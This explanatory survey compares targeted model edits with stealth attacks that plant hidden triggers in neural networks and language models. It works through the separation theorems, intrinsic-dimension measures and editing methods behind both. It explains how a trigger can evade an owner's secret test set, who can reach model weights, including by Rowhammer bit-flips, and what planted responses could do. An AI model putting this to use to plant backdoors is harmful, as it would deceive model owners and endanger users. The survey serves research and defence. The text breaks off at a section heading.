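# Does High-Dimensional Geometry Help Targeted Fixes and Hidden Triggers in AI Models Equally?

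## What are a targeted fix and a hidden trigger, and why compare them?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them and passes on a new list. Numbers called weights set how strongly each incoming value counts. During training, a separate program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until most of the answers are right. After that the weights usually stay the same, and the file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the model.

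Suppose the finished model gets one input wrong. A targeted fix is an edit by the model's owner meant to correct that answer and change nothing else. A hidden trigger is a similar edit by someone else with access to the model's file, who wants the model to misbehave on an input they choose and still pass every test the owner runs. We can compare the two because both aim to change a single answer and depend on the same geometry to do it.

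### Feature vectors and neurons

An input's feature vector is the list of numbers that a chosen layer uses to represent it. In a toy network that detects pedestrians in pictures, one of the last layers might produce only two numbers per picture, so each picture is a point on a sheet of paper. Four pictures might have the feature vectors (4, 1), (1, 3), (0, 2) and (3, 4), where the network classifies the first three correctly but wrongly detects a pedestrian in the fourth, which shows a lamp post.

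A single artificial neuron can repair this. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold and applies an output rule. Under the most common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, it passes on the result if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For a feature vector x, weights w and threshold b, the output is max(0, w·x − b), where w·x is the weighted sum. With weights 0.6 and 0.8 and threshold 4, the weighted sum for the lamp post is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the output is 1. For the other three pictures the sums are 3.2, 3.0 and 1.6, all below the threshold, so the output is zero. This neuron is a detector unit, meaning that its output is positive on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other. Here the boundary is the line where the weighted sum equals 4. To finish the repair, an engineer connects the detector unit to the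 network's final score with a large negative weight, which cancels the false report whenever the unit's output is positive.

In two dimensions, the trick fails easily. If we add a fifth picture at (3, 5), the lamp post sits inside the triangle formed by (3, 5), (4, 1) and (1, 3), and no straight line can separate it from the rest. But real feature vectors have far more than two coordinates. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) used a pedestrian detector whose feature vectors had 4,096. With that many dimensions, under fairly broad conditions, a random point is almost never enclosed by the others in this way. The same idea applies to language models. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) represents a whole prompt as one point, using the numbers that enter a chosen block of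 the model at the prompt's last word or word fragment.

### The targeted fix

*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) explains why retraining a model with the right answer included is rarely a practical way to fix a single error. Keeping the model's existing skills would require the full set of training data, and each fix would take a large amount of computing. Retraining may also introduce new errors, and nobody can say beforehand how likely it is to damage something that worked.

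Their alternative is a corrector, a small device that an engineer adds to the finished model. It combines a classifier, which identifies situations where the model is likely to go wrong, with a replacement decision for those situations. The classifier can use the model's inputs, internal signals and outputs. The original model stays intact, so its owner can always remove the corrector.

A model edit goes further and changes the weights. Sutton and colleagues aimed to correct hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical statements by a language model, one at a time. They wanted each correction to be reversible and to come with a mathematical guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. One of their methods overwrites a few existing weights and leaves the model's code and structure unchanged. This matters to an owner whose model was expensive to train and may already be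 certified by a regulator.

Whichever tool the owner picks, the fix must change the model's known wrong response and leave all its other responses the same.

### The hidden trigger

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has placed in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be one particular input or a pattern that can be added to many inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) gives the standard example of a pattern, a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the attacker's label. NIST points out that either kind of trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's ordinary performance suffers and its users become suspicious.

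Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, turn this into a precise problem. The owner keeps a secret test set V, a list of inputs together with the answers that the untouched model gives to them, and checks from time to time that the model still reproduces those answers. The attacker does not know what is in V, only an upper limit on its size. Write F(u) for the original model's score on an input u, and F′(u) for the score after the attacker's change. A stealth attack with trigger t succeeds if

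- |F′(u) − F(u)| ≤ ε for every u in V, and
- |F′(t) − F(t)| ≥ Δ.

Here ε is a tolerance, which may be zero, and Δ is a shift large enough to change the answer to the one the attacker wants.

These two lines also describe a targeted fix if V is a collection of inputs on which the model works properly and t is the known error. Tyukin and colleagues note that the definition includes no notion of a "correct" answer. In the toy example, someone who wanted the detector to overlook one particular pedestrian, whose picture landed at (3, 4), would install the same neuron with the same weights, threshold and negative connection.

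The formula doesn't capture the differences between a fix and a trigger. The owner has the examples that need protecting and can test a fix on them before releasing it, while the attacker has to get past a test set that only the owner has seen. But the attacker chooses the trigger, whereas the owner must fix whichever error turns up, wherever its feature vector lies. There is no reason to assume that these advantages cancel out. The two may also want different things from the detector unit. Under the 2016 proposal, correctors were supposed to generalise, so that one correction would also catch similar errors. An attacker has good reason to prefer a narrow trigger, because each additional input that activates it is another chance of being found out.

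### Three kinds of attack

Hostile changes to a model's answers come in three kinds, and only one of them is the mirror image of a targeted fix.

An attacker can cause errors without changing the model by altering its input. An adversarial example is an input with a small, often imperceptible change that leads the model to the wrong answer. For instance, a little graffiti on a stop sign can make an image classifier misclassify it as a speed limit sign. The attacker exploits a weakness that the model already has.

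Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds chosen examples to the training data. Ordinary training then builds the backdoor into the weights. This is easier than it sounds for large models, because developers gather their training data from all over the web. NIST describes how an attacker might buy some of the internet domains on a published list of data sources and replace their content. But the attacker has little control over how the training turns out, and the usual measure of success is loose because it lets performance on the owner's tests vary within the margin the owner expects. The bad examples also remain in the dataset, where someone inspecting it may find them.

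The third kind of attack alters the weights of a finished model. It needs no retraining, and the attacker can hold the model to a much stricter standard. With a ReLU detector unit, the change on the secret test set can be exactly zero, because the unit adds nothing below its threshold, as in the toy example. NIST classifies such attacks as "model poisoning", even though the attacker need not touch any training data.

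This third attack would be easy for an attacker who had the secret test set and could retrain a large part of the network. The attacker could train it to give the old answers on the test set and a new one on the trigger. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, therefore posed a harder problem, in which the attacker doesn't know what is in the test set and can change only a single unit.

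### Who can reach the weights?

This kind of attacker needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and all its weights, not just its answers. The altered file must also end up where the owner or users will run it.

In the 2020 paper, the attacker is an insider, a disgruntled or corrupt member of a large software team. The 2021 paper adds IT staff where the model runs and a range of outsiders. Many organisations download models from public repositories, adapt networks trained by others, or pay a cloud company to do the training, and each of these gives another party access to the weights. Sutton and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a language model is trusting every person and computer that has had access to its weights, including whoever redistributed it.

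The computers belong on that list because malicious software can also alter weights. *ROBBIN* (2026) and *BridgeHammer* (2026) study how to plant backdoors in models already in use through Rowhammer, a technique in which a program disturbs a computer's memory chips until stored bits flip. *BridgeHammer* cites earlier work in which one flipped bit was enough for some models. These attacks do not rely on the geometry of a detector unit, but they show that an attacker can change the weights without permission to edit the file.

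The harm a planted response can do depends on what the model is connected to. Sutton and colleagues mention models that run code or query databases, where such a response could install a virus or delete records. They add that the owner might mistake the attack for an ordinary hallucination.

### How the question arose

People in computing long saw high dimension as a problem. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote of a "curse of dimensionality", in which each yes-or-no attribute added to a problem doubles the number of combinations to check. In the 1990s Paul Kainen pointed out that some problems become easier in high dimension, and in 2000 the statistician David Donoho made this "blessing of dimensionality" a theme of his programme for data analysis.

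In their 2016 paper, Gorban, Burton and colleagues applied the blessing of dimensionality to repairs. They wanted to correct mistakes in a system that is already in use and too expensive to retrain. The corrector had to be made of parts the network already uses, need little computation to run, and be quick to build in one step. Most importantly, it had to leave the rest of the system's behaviour unchanged, even over a set of inputs much larger than the number of dimensions. They argued that a single neuron could meet these requirements because the dimension was high.

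*Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) assumed that all AI systems make errors and presented simple linear classifiers as the way to correct those errors without damaging the system. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) described cascades, in which a corrected system can receive further correctors. By January 2020, when *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) reviewed the field, researchers had tried correctors on face detection and sign-language translation, and the group held a patent with industrial partners. The review advised using large dimension properly rather than fearing or avoiding it.

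The paper that introduced stealth attacks appeared in the same year, and two of its three authors, Tyukin and Gorban, had spent the previous years working on correctors. It identified the dimension of a model's decision-making space as a major contributor to the danger. For the step that gives the attack its probability of success, the proof cites a proposition in the 2018 paper on correction by linear discriminants. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) states that the ability to correct an AI system also opens the possibility of attacking it, and calls the blessing and the curse two sides of the same coin.

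Targeted fixes and hidden triggers share a mechanism, but owners and attackers may not benefit from it equally. Comparing them requires answering three questions. Are the two uses equally easy, given that the owner knows the test set and the attacker picks the trigger? Can a defender find the hostile change, or undo it without finding it? How do these answers change as the dimension grows? The last question requires a careful definition of "dimension" because, as Grechuk and colleagues note, data that lie along a straight line are one-dimensional however many coordinates each point has.

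## Why can one input be cut off from all the others?

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random point is almost never enclosed by the others the way the lamp post was enclosed by the triangle. A single flat boundary can therefore usually separate any one point from all the rest, and a simple formula gives that boundary. How well this holds for a real network's feature vectors depends on how they are spread out.

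### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The inner product of two vectors, written ⟨x, y⟩, is the weighted sum that a neuron computes. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

We can rotate two random n-dimensional vectors of length 1 together, without changing the angle between them, until the first is (1, 0, …, 0). Their inner product is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/n on average. The typical size of the inner product is therefore 1/√n, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions. The pedestrian detector's feature vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the typical size for them is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

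Inner products well above the typical size are extremely rare. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) show why with a geometric argument in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*. The part of a ball of radius 1 that reaches further than t in a chosen direction fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²). Volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of the radius, so that part holds at most ½(1 − t²)^(n/2) of the original ball's volume, which is less than ½exp(−nt²/2). A similar argument for vectors of length exactly 1 shows that the inner product exceeds t with probability at most exp(−nt²/2).

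For t = 0.1 and n = 100, the bound is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, which is not much use. The true probability is about 0.16, because 0.1 is the typical size when n = 100. For the same t and n = 4,096, the exponent is −20.48 and the probability is at most 1.3 in a billion.

Mathematicians call this kind of effect concentration of measure. A quantity that depends a little on each of many random coordinates, such as the length of a vector, is almost always close to its average. In n dimensions, the share of a unit ball's volume within distance r of the centre is rⁿ, so in 100 dimensions 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. The 2020 review by Gorban and colleagues traces these ideas back to the statistical physics of Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs. It also describes a drawback, which is that distances between random points become nearly equal, so methods that look for a point's nearest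 neighbours fail.

### From one pair of points to a million

Suppose an engineer wants a detector unit that responds to one feature vector, y, and to no others. The simplest choice is to use y as the weights. The boundary is then perpendicular to the line from the centre of the data to y. The unit's weighted sum is ⟨y, y⟩ for y and ⟨x, y⟩ for another point x, so some threshold separates them whenever ⟨x, y⟩ < ⟨y, y⟩. The toy detector for the lamp post at (3, 4) worked this way, since its weights, 0.6 and 0.8, were the lamp post's coordinates divided by the vector's length, 5.

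Researchers call this condition Fisher separability, after the statistician Ronald Fisher. His classic method for telling two groups apart reduces to it when the data are centered at the origin and spread equally in every direction. Other flat boundaries might separate the input even when this condition fails, but finding them takes a search.

For a given x, a choice of y fails when ⟨x, y⟩ ≥ ⟨y, y⟩. The values of y that fail form a ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to x. If all the points lie within distance 1 of the centre, this ball has a radius of at most ½, so it fills at most 2^(−n) of the n-dimensional unit ball. That is at most a quarter of the disc in two dimensions, and less than a thousandth of the ball in ten.

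Each of M other points has its own failure ball, and y must avoid them all. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. It holds even if the events are related, and here it gives a total of at most M·2^(−n). This is the simplest stochastic separation theorem:

*Let x₁, …, x_M be any points in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and draw y uniformly from the ball. With probability at least 1 − M·2^(−n), the boundary perpendicular to y separates y from all of them.*

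For M = 1,000,000, the limit on the probability of failure is

- 0.95 at n = 20, which guarantees almost nothing;
- 0.00093 at n = 30, or about 1 in 1,070;
- 7.9 × 10⁻²⁵ at n = 100.

Ten more dimensions cut the risk about a thousandfold, or allow a thousand times as many other points at the same risk.

Grechuk and colleagues point out that the other points need not be random and can be anywhere in the ball, as long as y is drawn at random and independently of them. This matters for comparing owners and attackers, because someone who can draw y at random has a guarantee that covers even points they have never seen, while someone stuck with a particular y can only hope that it behaves like a random draw.

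Separating every point from every other is harder, because the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of points. If both points in a pair are uniform draws in n dimensions, the pair fails with probability exactly ½·2^(−n). A million points in 30 dimensions would produce about 466 failures on average, and lowering that average below 0.01 takes 46 dimensions. The 2017 paper proved that 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions are all separable with probability at least 99%. The exact count by Grechuk and colleagues raised the number of points to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

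A practical detector also needs some margin so that it still fires when y varies slightly. We can require ⟨x, y⟩ < α⟨y, y⟩ for some α below 1, such as the toy detector's 0.8. The failure balls then have a radius of up to 1/(2α), and the limit becomes M·(2α)^(−n), which is useful only if α is above ½. In low dimensions, the margin can remove the guarantee entirely. With α = 0.8 and a million other points, the limit is 0.75 at n = 30 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ at n = 100.

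A second neuron makes a point much easier to isolate. If the first boundary leaves fewer than n other points on the wrong side, a second boundary perpendicular to it can generally remove them. Gorban and Tyukin calculate that in 100 dimensions two neurons would isolate a random point from 7 × 10¹⁶ others with a failure probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

### Data that do not fill a ball evenly

Feature vectors probably don't spread evenly through a ball, but the theorems still hold for quite uneven data if very distant points are rare and no small region holds a large share of the data. In the version by Grechuk and colleagues, the density from which y is drawn may exceed the uniform density by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension n. In one of their examples, with 100 dimensions and α = 0.8, some regions may be 3.1 × 10¹² times as dense as a uniform spread, and a random point is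 still separable from any 828,180 others with 99% probability. In 50 dimensions, the same calculation covers only 91 others.

Many familiar distributions are log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density is a concave function. Such a density has a single hump, and its tails shrink at least exponentially. For these distributions, the guaranteed number of points that are all separable from one another grows only like exp(b√n) for some constant b, which is much slower than exponential growth in n. This is because, when each coordinate has an exponential tail, a single coordinate of size around √n can make two points inseparable, and the probability of that shrinks only like exp(−c√n). Grechuk and colleagues prove that no substantially better guarantee can hold for the whole family. For strongly log-concave data, whose tails shrink at least as fast as those of the normal distribution,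 the guaranteed number does grow exponentially in n.

They also calculated how many points can all be separated from one another with 99% probability, with no margin:

| Distribution | 50 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | 4.7 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Normal | 2,075 | 14 million | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Exponential, the same in every direction | 249 | 204,000 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

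All three rows grow exponentially, but the shape of the data makes an enormous difference at any given dimension.

In a product distribution, every coordinate varies independently of the others. If each coordinate lies between 0 and 1, the inner product of two points is a sum of many independent, bounded terms, so it is rarely far from its average. Gorban and Tyukin show that one random point is separable from the rest of a sample of M with 99% probability if M < (0.01/3)·exp(nσ⁴/2), where n is the number of coordinates and σ is a lower limit on the standard deviation of every coordinate. Because σ is raised to the fourth power, the limit on M is very sensitive to coordinates that hardly vary, and at σ = 0.1 the formula guarantees nothing even for 4,096 coordinates. When Gorban and Tyukin drew samples of 20,000 points from cubes of up to 5,000 dimensions, they found that points could be separable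 much more often than their estimates implied.

### Clusters and near-duplicates

Real data often break the second condition. A language model receives many prompts that differ by a single word, and a camera records the same street repeatedly.

Suppose x is a near-duplicate of y, so x = y + e for some small displacement e. Then ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨y, y⟩ + ⟨e, y⟩, and x lands on the wrong side of the boundary whenever e points even slightly outward. For a random e, this happens half the time in any number of dimensions. Adding a margin makes the problem worse, because with α = 0.8 the detector unit responds to every x that differs from y by less than a fifth of y's length.

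High dimension can still make the points in a crowded dataset separable if each point has its own random displacement that spreads over all the coordinates. Grechuk and colleagues consider 100,000 points that start anywhere in the ball and then move at random. If the points can move by up to half the ball's radius, all of them are separable in 1,000 dimensions with a probability of at least 0.9998. If they can move by only up to a tenth of the radius, a similar guarantee (0.96) needs 20,000 dimensions.

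Broad clusters do less harm than tight ones. The exponential guarantee extends to mixtures of strongly log-concave components if each component's centre is close to the overall centre, compared with the typical length of a vector in every component. Tight clusters far from the overall centre don't meet this condition.

Gorban and colleagues (2021) accept that data come in tight clusters, so they separate whole clusters instead of points. They model each cluster as a small ball, called a granule. A granule with a tenth of the radius of the whole space enlarges the failure ball, but the failure ball's share of the volume still shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. In an example with α = 0.9, a randomly placed granule is separable with 99% probability from about 92,600 others in 100 dimensions, but from only 30 in 50 dimensions.

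This helps an owner whose errors come in groups, since one boundary can cover the whole group, but it doesn't help someone who needs to change the answer to a single prompt without changing the answers to its near-duplicates.

### Intrinsic dimension

The number of coordinates in a feature vector is its ambient dimension, which the width of the layer fixes. What counts for separability is how much of the space the data effectively fill: if they lie along a line, no boundary can cut off a point between two others. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*, turn the failure probability itself into a measure of dimension. The version with an adjustable threshold, from the 2024 work on language models by Sutton and colleagues, is

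n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P(⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ).

Here D is the distribution of the feature vectors, which depends on the model, the layer and the kind of input. The vectors x and y are independent random draws from D, measured from a chosen centre, and P is the probability of the event in brackets. Since ⟨x − y, y⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩ − ⟨y, y⟩, the event at δ = 0 is the failure described above, in which x lies on or beyond the boundary through y. With a negative δ, points that fall just short of the boundary also count as failures, which adds a safety margin. The base-2 logarithm counts how many times the failure probability has halved, and the −1 sets the scale. If one pair in 2,048 fails, the probability has halved 11 times and the intrinsic dimension is 10.

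The scale is set so that n(D, 0) = d when D is uniform on the unit ball in d dimensions. To check this, fix x and let |x| be its length. The failing choices of y fill a ball of radius |x|/2, which is a fraction |x|^d/2^d of the unit ball's volume. As x varies, the probability that |x| is at most r is r^d, so |x|^d is uniform between 0 and 1 and averages ½. The failure probability is therefore ½·2^(−d) = 2^(−(d+1)). Its base-2 logarithm is −(d + 1), so n(D, 0) = −1 + d + 1 = d.

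The intrinsic dimension depends heavily on δ. All vectors on the surface of a sphere have the same length, so no two distinct points fail at δ = 0 and the intrinsic dimension is infinite. At δ = −0.9, every pair with an inner product of at least 0.1 counts as a failure. By the earlier bound, the surface of a sphere in 4,096 dimensions then has an intrinsic dimension of at least 28. Language models commonly rescale their feature vectors to lie on a sphere or a stretched version of one, so Sutton and colleagues use a slightly negative δ in their bound on false activations.

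The choice of centre matters too. If all the feature vectors share a large component, they point in roughly the same direction and their inner products are large. Subtracting the average vector removes this component.

The 2023 paper also defines a relative intrinsic dimension, in which y comes from one distribution and x from another. Swapping the two distributions can change the result. Take two separate balls of data, with the centre in the middle of the first. A point y from the second ball is always separable from the first, so the relative dimension is infinite. If the balls swap roles, then in one dimension the boundary fails half the time and the relative dimension is 0. So it is easy to isolate an unusual input from ordinary ones, but it can be hard to isolate an ordinary input from unusual ones. An attacker who can choose an unusual trigger may benefit from this, but an owner benefits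 only if the error happens to be unusual.

### How many dimensions do real feature vectors fill?

Tyukin and colleagues give a clear example of how ambient dimension can mislead. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and examined a layer with 128 coordinates. Most of the layer's ReLU units output zero for any given picture, leaving an average of only 8.87 non-zero coordinates.

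Their secret test set held 1,000 images. With n = 128, the formula M·2^(−n) puts the probability of failure at no more than 3 × 10⁻³⁶. With n = 9 it gives 1.95, which is greater than 1 and so provides no guarantee. Neither figure is a real forecast for this network. Different pictures can have different non-zero coordinates, so the whole collection may fill more than nine dimensions. The number of non-zero coordinates isn't the same quantity as n(D, δ), but it is a rough guide to how freely a feature vector can move near a given picture.

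The pedestrian detector had more dimensions than it needed for this kind of separation. In a test that Gorban and colleagues describe in their 2020 review, researchers reduced its 4,096 coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. They then tried to separate 25 false detections from the training images with one neuron. The neuron did this without any damage to the training results when they kept more than 87 directions, but the separation was imperfect with 50 or fewer.

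Sutton and colleagues estimated n(D, δ) for language models from 20,000 prompts sampled from Wikipedia, at various layers of Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. It was typically far below the number of coordinates in the feature vectors. Although that number is the same throughout a model, n(D, δ) was low in the early layers and highest about halfway through. Sutton and colleagues suggest that training itself affects how easy a model is to edit or attack.

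*Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) notes that a finite sample limits how high a dimension a separability-based estimate can reveal. With 20,000 prompts, there are about 400 million ordered pairs. If one pair fails, the formula gives about 27.6, and if none fail, it gives infinity, so the estimate can't distinguish an intrinsic dimension of 40 from one of 400. The paper adds that many other common estimators level off at a few tens of dimensions.

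More recent measurements define dimension differently. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, studied Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa models. They treated the vectors for all the words and word fragments in a text as a cloud of points, and estimated its dimension from how the points connect at different scales. Most well-formed texts had an estimated dimension between about 5 and 15, although their vectors had hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The average was around 8 for scientific writing, 9 for encyclopedic text and 10.5 for creative or opinion writing. The range is narrow partly because the researchers had discarded texts with estimates below 2 or above 18. They also found signs that the clouds are strongly curved, since a cloud with only about ten dimensions locally seemed to need about 60 straight directions to describe it.

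In 2025 work summarised by Pedashenko and colleagues, Ruppik and colleagues found that common words sit in simple, low-dimensional neighbourhoods and rare or specialised terms in higher-dimensional ones. The local dimension was uniformly low in the lower layers, and higher and more variable in the upper layers. If separability follows the same pattern, a rare term would be easier to isolate than a common one, though Ruppik and colleagues didn't test this.

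We can't put these recent figures into M·2^(−n), because they describe the words within one text, whereas a detector unit has to separate one prompt from other prompts. They also measure a different property from n. Points on a circle form a one-dimensional curve, so an estimator of this kind would give a value of about 1. But a straight line can cut off any one of those points from the rest, and n(D, 0) is infinite. With a small margin, at δ = −0.02, n is still about 3. A low dimension in the 2026 study's sense therefore doesn't rule out easy separation.

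## How does the geometry make corrections cheap, and how good are they?

Corrections take little computation mainly because an engineer can use a formula to define a flat boundary around one feature vector, without having to search for it. According to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), training the language model LLaMA cost more than $2.4 million and took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors. By contrast, to build a detector unit for one error, an engineer runs the model on the input that caused it, reads off the feature vector and does a little arithmetic.

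### One neuron for one error

The 2016 pedestrian detector shows that using the right formula matters a great deal. Gorban and colleagues trained the network on 114,000 pictures with pedestrians and 375,000 without, and it classified all of them correctly. On new pictures, it sometimes reported pedestrians that weren't there. The researchers picked 25 of these false detections at random and built a one-neuron corrector for each.

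The simplest corrector subtracted the average feature vector from the data and used the false detection's vector as the weights. It removed the error every time, but on average it also cancelled about 2,400 of the 114,000 correct pedestrian detections (2.1%). The formula suits data that spread equally in every direction, but these feature vectors varied far more in some directions than in others.

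A second formula allowed for this. The weights were

w = C⁻¹(y − x̄),

where y is the feature vector of the error, x̄ is the average feature vector and C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the data spread widely. The researchers could not reliably invert C for all 4,096 coordinates, so they first reduced the data to the 50 directions of greatest variation. Each of the 25 correctors then removed its error without losing any of the 114,000 correct detections.

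The pictures to protect in this test came from the network's own training set, and new video was harder. In street footage from Nottingham, with 2,896 correct and 189 false detections, a neuron built to cancel a single error still lost no correct detections, but neurons built to cancel more errors lost more of them. The researchers also tried a support vector machine, a method that searches for a good boundary instead of computing one from a formula. On one test video it removed all 31 false detections and lost one of 490 correct ones. On another it removed all nine false detections but lost 118 of 4,288 correct ones.

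The neurons built by formula did better than the support vector machine in one respect, generalisation. They cancelled noticeably more errors than the engineers had built them to fix, as the designers of correctors had hoped.

### One neuron for thousands of errors

In *Blessing of dimensionality at the edge*, Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when errors are almost as common as correct answers. They ran a simple face detector on street video from Montreal and collected 21,896 correct and 9,372 false detections. They built correctors from half of these and tested them on the other half. A single flat boundary removed 90% of the false detections, along with about 5% of the correct ones. Building the correctors took about three minutes on a laptop, and a small processor like those in cameras could apply the boundary to a picture in less than a millisecond.

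In high dimensions, one boundary can separate two large groups that overlap. Suppose each group fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, with the centres a distance ε apart. A boundary halfway between the centres leaves at most (1 − ε²/4)^(n/2) of either group on the wrong side. With ε = 0.3, the two groups would mostly overlap in two dimensions. But in 200 dimensions, the number the researchers had reduced their pictures to, at most 10% of either group is on the wrong side, and in 2,000 dimensions at most about one in 7.6 billion. A small average difference between errors and correct answers is therefore enough for a useful filter.

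The filter improved when the researchers divided the errors into 100 clusters and built a boundary for each. For any new picture, only the nearest cluster's boundary could cancel the detection, which causes fewer false activations than letting all 100 boundaries act at once.

### The parts of an edit

A correction to a language model has to do more than cancel a false report, because it must also supply the right words. The structure of the model makes this possible. Language models contain feed-forward blocks, which in simplified form compute

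B(x) = x + W₂σ(W₁η(x)).

Here x is a feature vector, η is a normalisation step that rescales it, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is the activation function, either ReLU or a smooth variant of it. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's weights. The matching column of W₂ is the vector that the neuron adds to the block's output, in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds. Together, the row and column form a rule for what to add when the input matches a certain pattern.

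An edit by Sutton and colleagues installs one such rule. Let τ be the feature vector of the prompt that needs correcting, scaled to length 1, and let φ(p) be the scaled feature vector of any prompt p. The detector unit receives

f(p) = α(⟨φ(p), τ⟩ − (1 − θ)).

The threshold is 1 − θ, and the researchers used θ = 0.005 in all their experiments, so f(p) is positive only if φ(p) points within 5.7 degrees of τ. The factor α, which they set to 10,000, scales up the response, so that f is 50 at τ itself and −9,950 for a vector at right angles to τ. Smooth activation functions need such a strongly negative input to bring their output practically to zero.

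The remaining part is the replacement output, the vector in the column of W₂. No formula gives this vector, so the researchers start with a guess and adjust it step by step until the model produces the wanted text. This is the only search in the procedure, and it adjusts one vector instead of billions of weights. Evaluating a finished edit took 20 to 30 seconds on a single graphics card.

An owner can install the rule by overwriting an existing neuron or by adding a block, which Sutton and colleagues call a jet-pack. The block holds one row and one column for each edit, so the owner can delete any correction without disturbing the others. The owner can also check for conflicts in advance by computing the inner products between the detectors.

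### Why normalisation makes a detector selective

Without normalisation, a very long feature vector can set off a detector even if it points well away from τ, because the inner product grows with length. Normalisation gives all the vectors the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and a flat boundary near the edge of the sphere cuts off only a small cap around τ.

In the toy pedestrian detector, no straight line could separate the lamp post at (3, 4) from the other pictures after a fifth picture at (3, 5) enclosed it in a triangle. Dividing every vector by its length moves the lamp post to (0.6, 0.8). Its inner product is then 0.9947 with the fifth picture and at most 0.949 with the other three, so an inner-product threshold of 0.995 separates it from all four. But this discards length, so a picture at (6, 8) would be indistinguishable from the lamp post.

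For vectors of length 1, |x − τ|² = 2 − 2⟨x, τ⟩, so a larger inner product means a smaller distance. With θ = 0.005, the detector responds exactly when x is within 0.1 of τ. Two earlier editing methods fit the same description.

GRACE, the method of Hartvigsen and colleagues, stores corrections in a list outside the model's weights. Each entry contains the feature vector of a past error (the key), a replacement output and a radius. If a new feature vector falls within the radius of the nearest key, the layer outputs the stored replacement. Otherwise the model runs as before. On normalised vectors, this is a detector unit with its threshold written as a distance. Because of the lookup, a small question-answering model took 1.32 times as long to run with GRACE attached.

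*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds one neuron to the last feed-forward block of a model for each mistake. For generated text, it adds one for each wrong word or word fragment. It trains the detector's weights instead of computing them, penalising any response to 40,000 stored feature vectors from other inputs. One edit took 7 to 19 seconds.

### How often does a detector respond to the wrong prompt?

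Sutton and colleagues answer this with a theorem that uses the intrinsic dimension n(D, δ), which measures how rarely random pairs of feature vectors fail to be separable:

*Fix the prompt to be corrected and a threshold parameter θ between 0 and 1. If we draw another prompt at random from a distribution D, it activates the detector with probability at most 2^(−½(1+n)), where n is the intrinsic dimension of the normalised feature vectors at δ = 2θ(θ − 2).*

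The proof compares two independent random prompts. If each activates the detector with probability P, both do so with probability P². When both do, their feature vectors lie in the small cap around τ and are close to each other, with an inner product of at least 2(1 − θ)² − 1. Therefore ⟨x − y, y⟩ is at least 2(1 − θ)² − 2, which equals 2θ(θ − 2), or δ. By the definition of n, a random pair is that close with probability 2^(−(1+n)). So P² is at most 2^(−(1+n)), and taking the square root gives the theorem.

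Suppose that an owner corrects one prompt and the model then receives a million random ones.

- For n = 20, the limit is 2^(−10.5), or one in 1,448. The owner should expect at most 691 false activations.
- For n = 40, the limit is 2^(−20.5), or one in 1.48 million. The expected number is at most 0.67.

Halving this limit takes two extra dimensions. One was enough in the simplest separation theorem, where y is drawn at random from a ball. But the new theorem holds for any target, however crowded its surroundings, which is useful to an owner because they cannot choose where an error lies.

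With many edits, the limits for the individual detectors add up. For 10,000 edits and n = 40, at most 0.67% of random prompts would activate at least one detector. With n = 20, the sum is 6.9, and a limit above 1 guarantees nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the prompts are random samples from D, but users repeat popular questions and rephrase the ones that got bad answers. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is a variant of the same question, and that the inner products between these variants all exceed 0.98. Then at least one pair of prompts in a million consists of two variants. At θ = 0.005, this keeps n below 19, and the limit cannot fall below one in a thousand. If the owner measures n on Wikipedia text instead, the limit may be much lower, but it will apply only to prompts that resemble Wikipedia.

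A value as high as n = 40 is also hard to confirm, because an owner would need about 2.1 million prompts to expect one pair close enough to count.

### Tests on three language models

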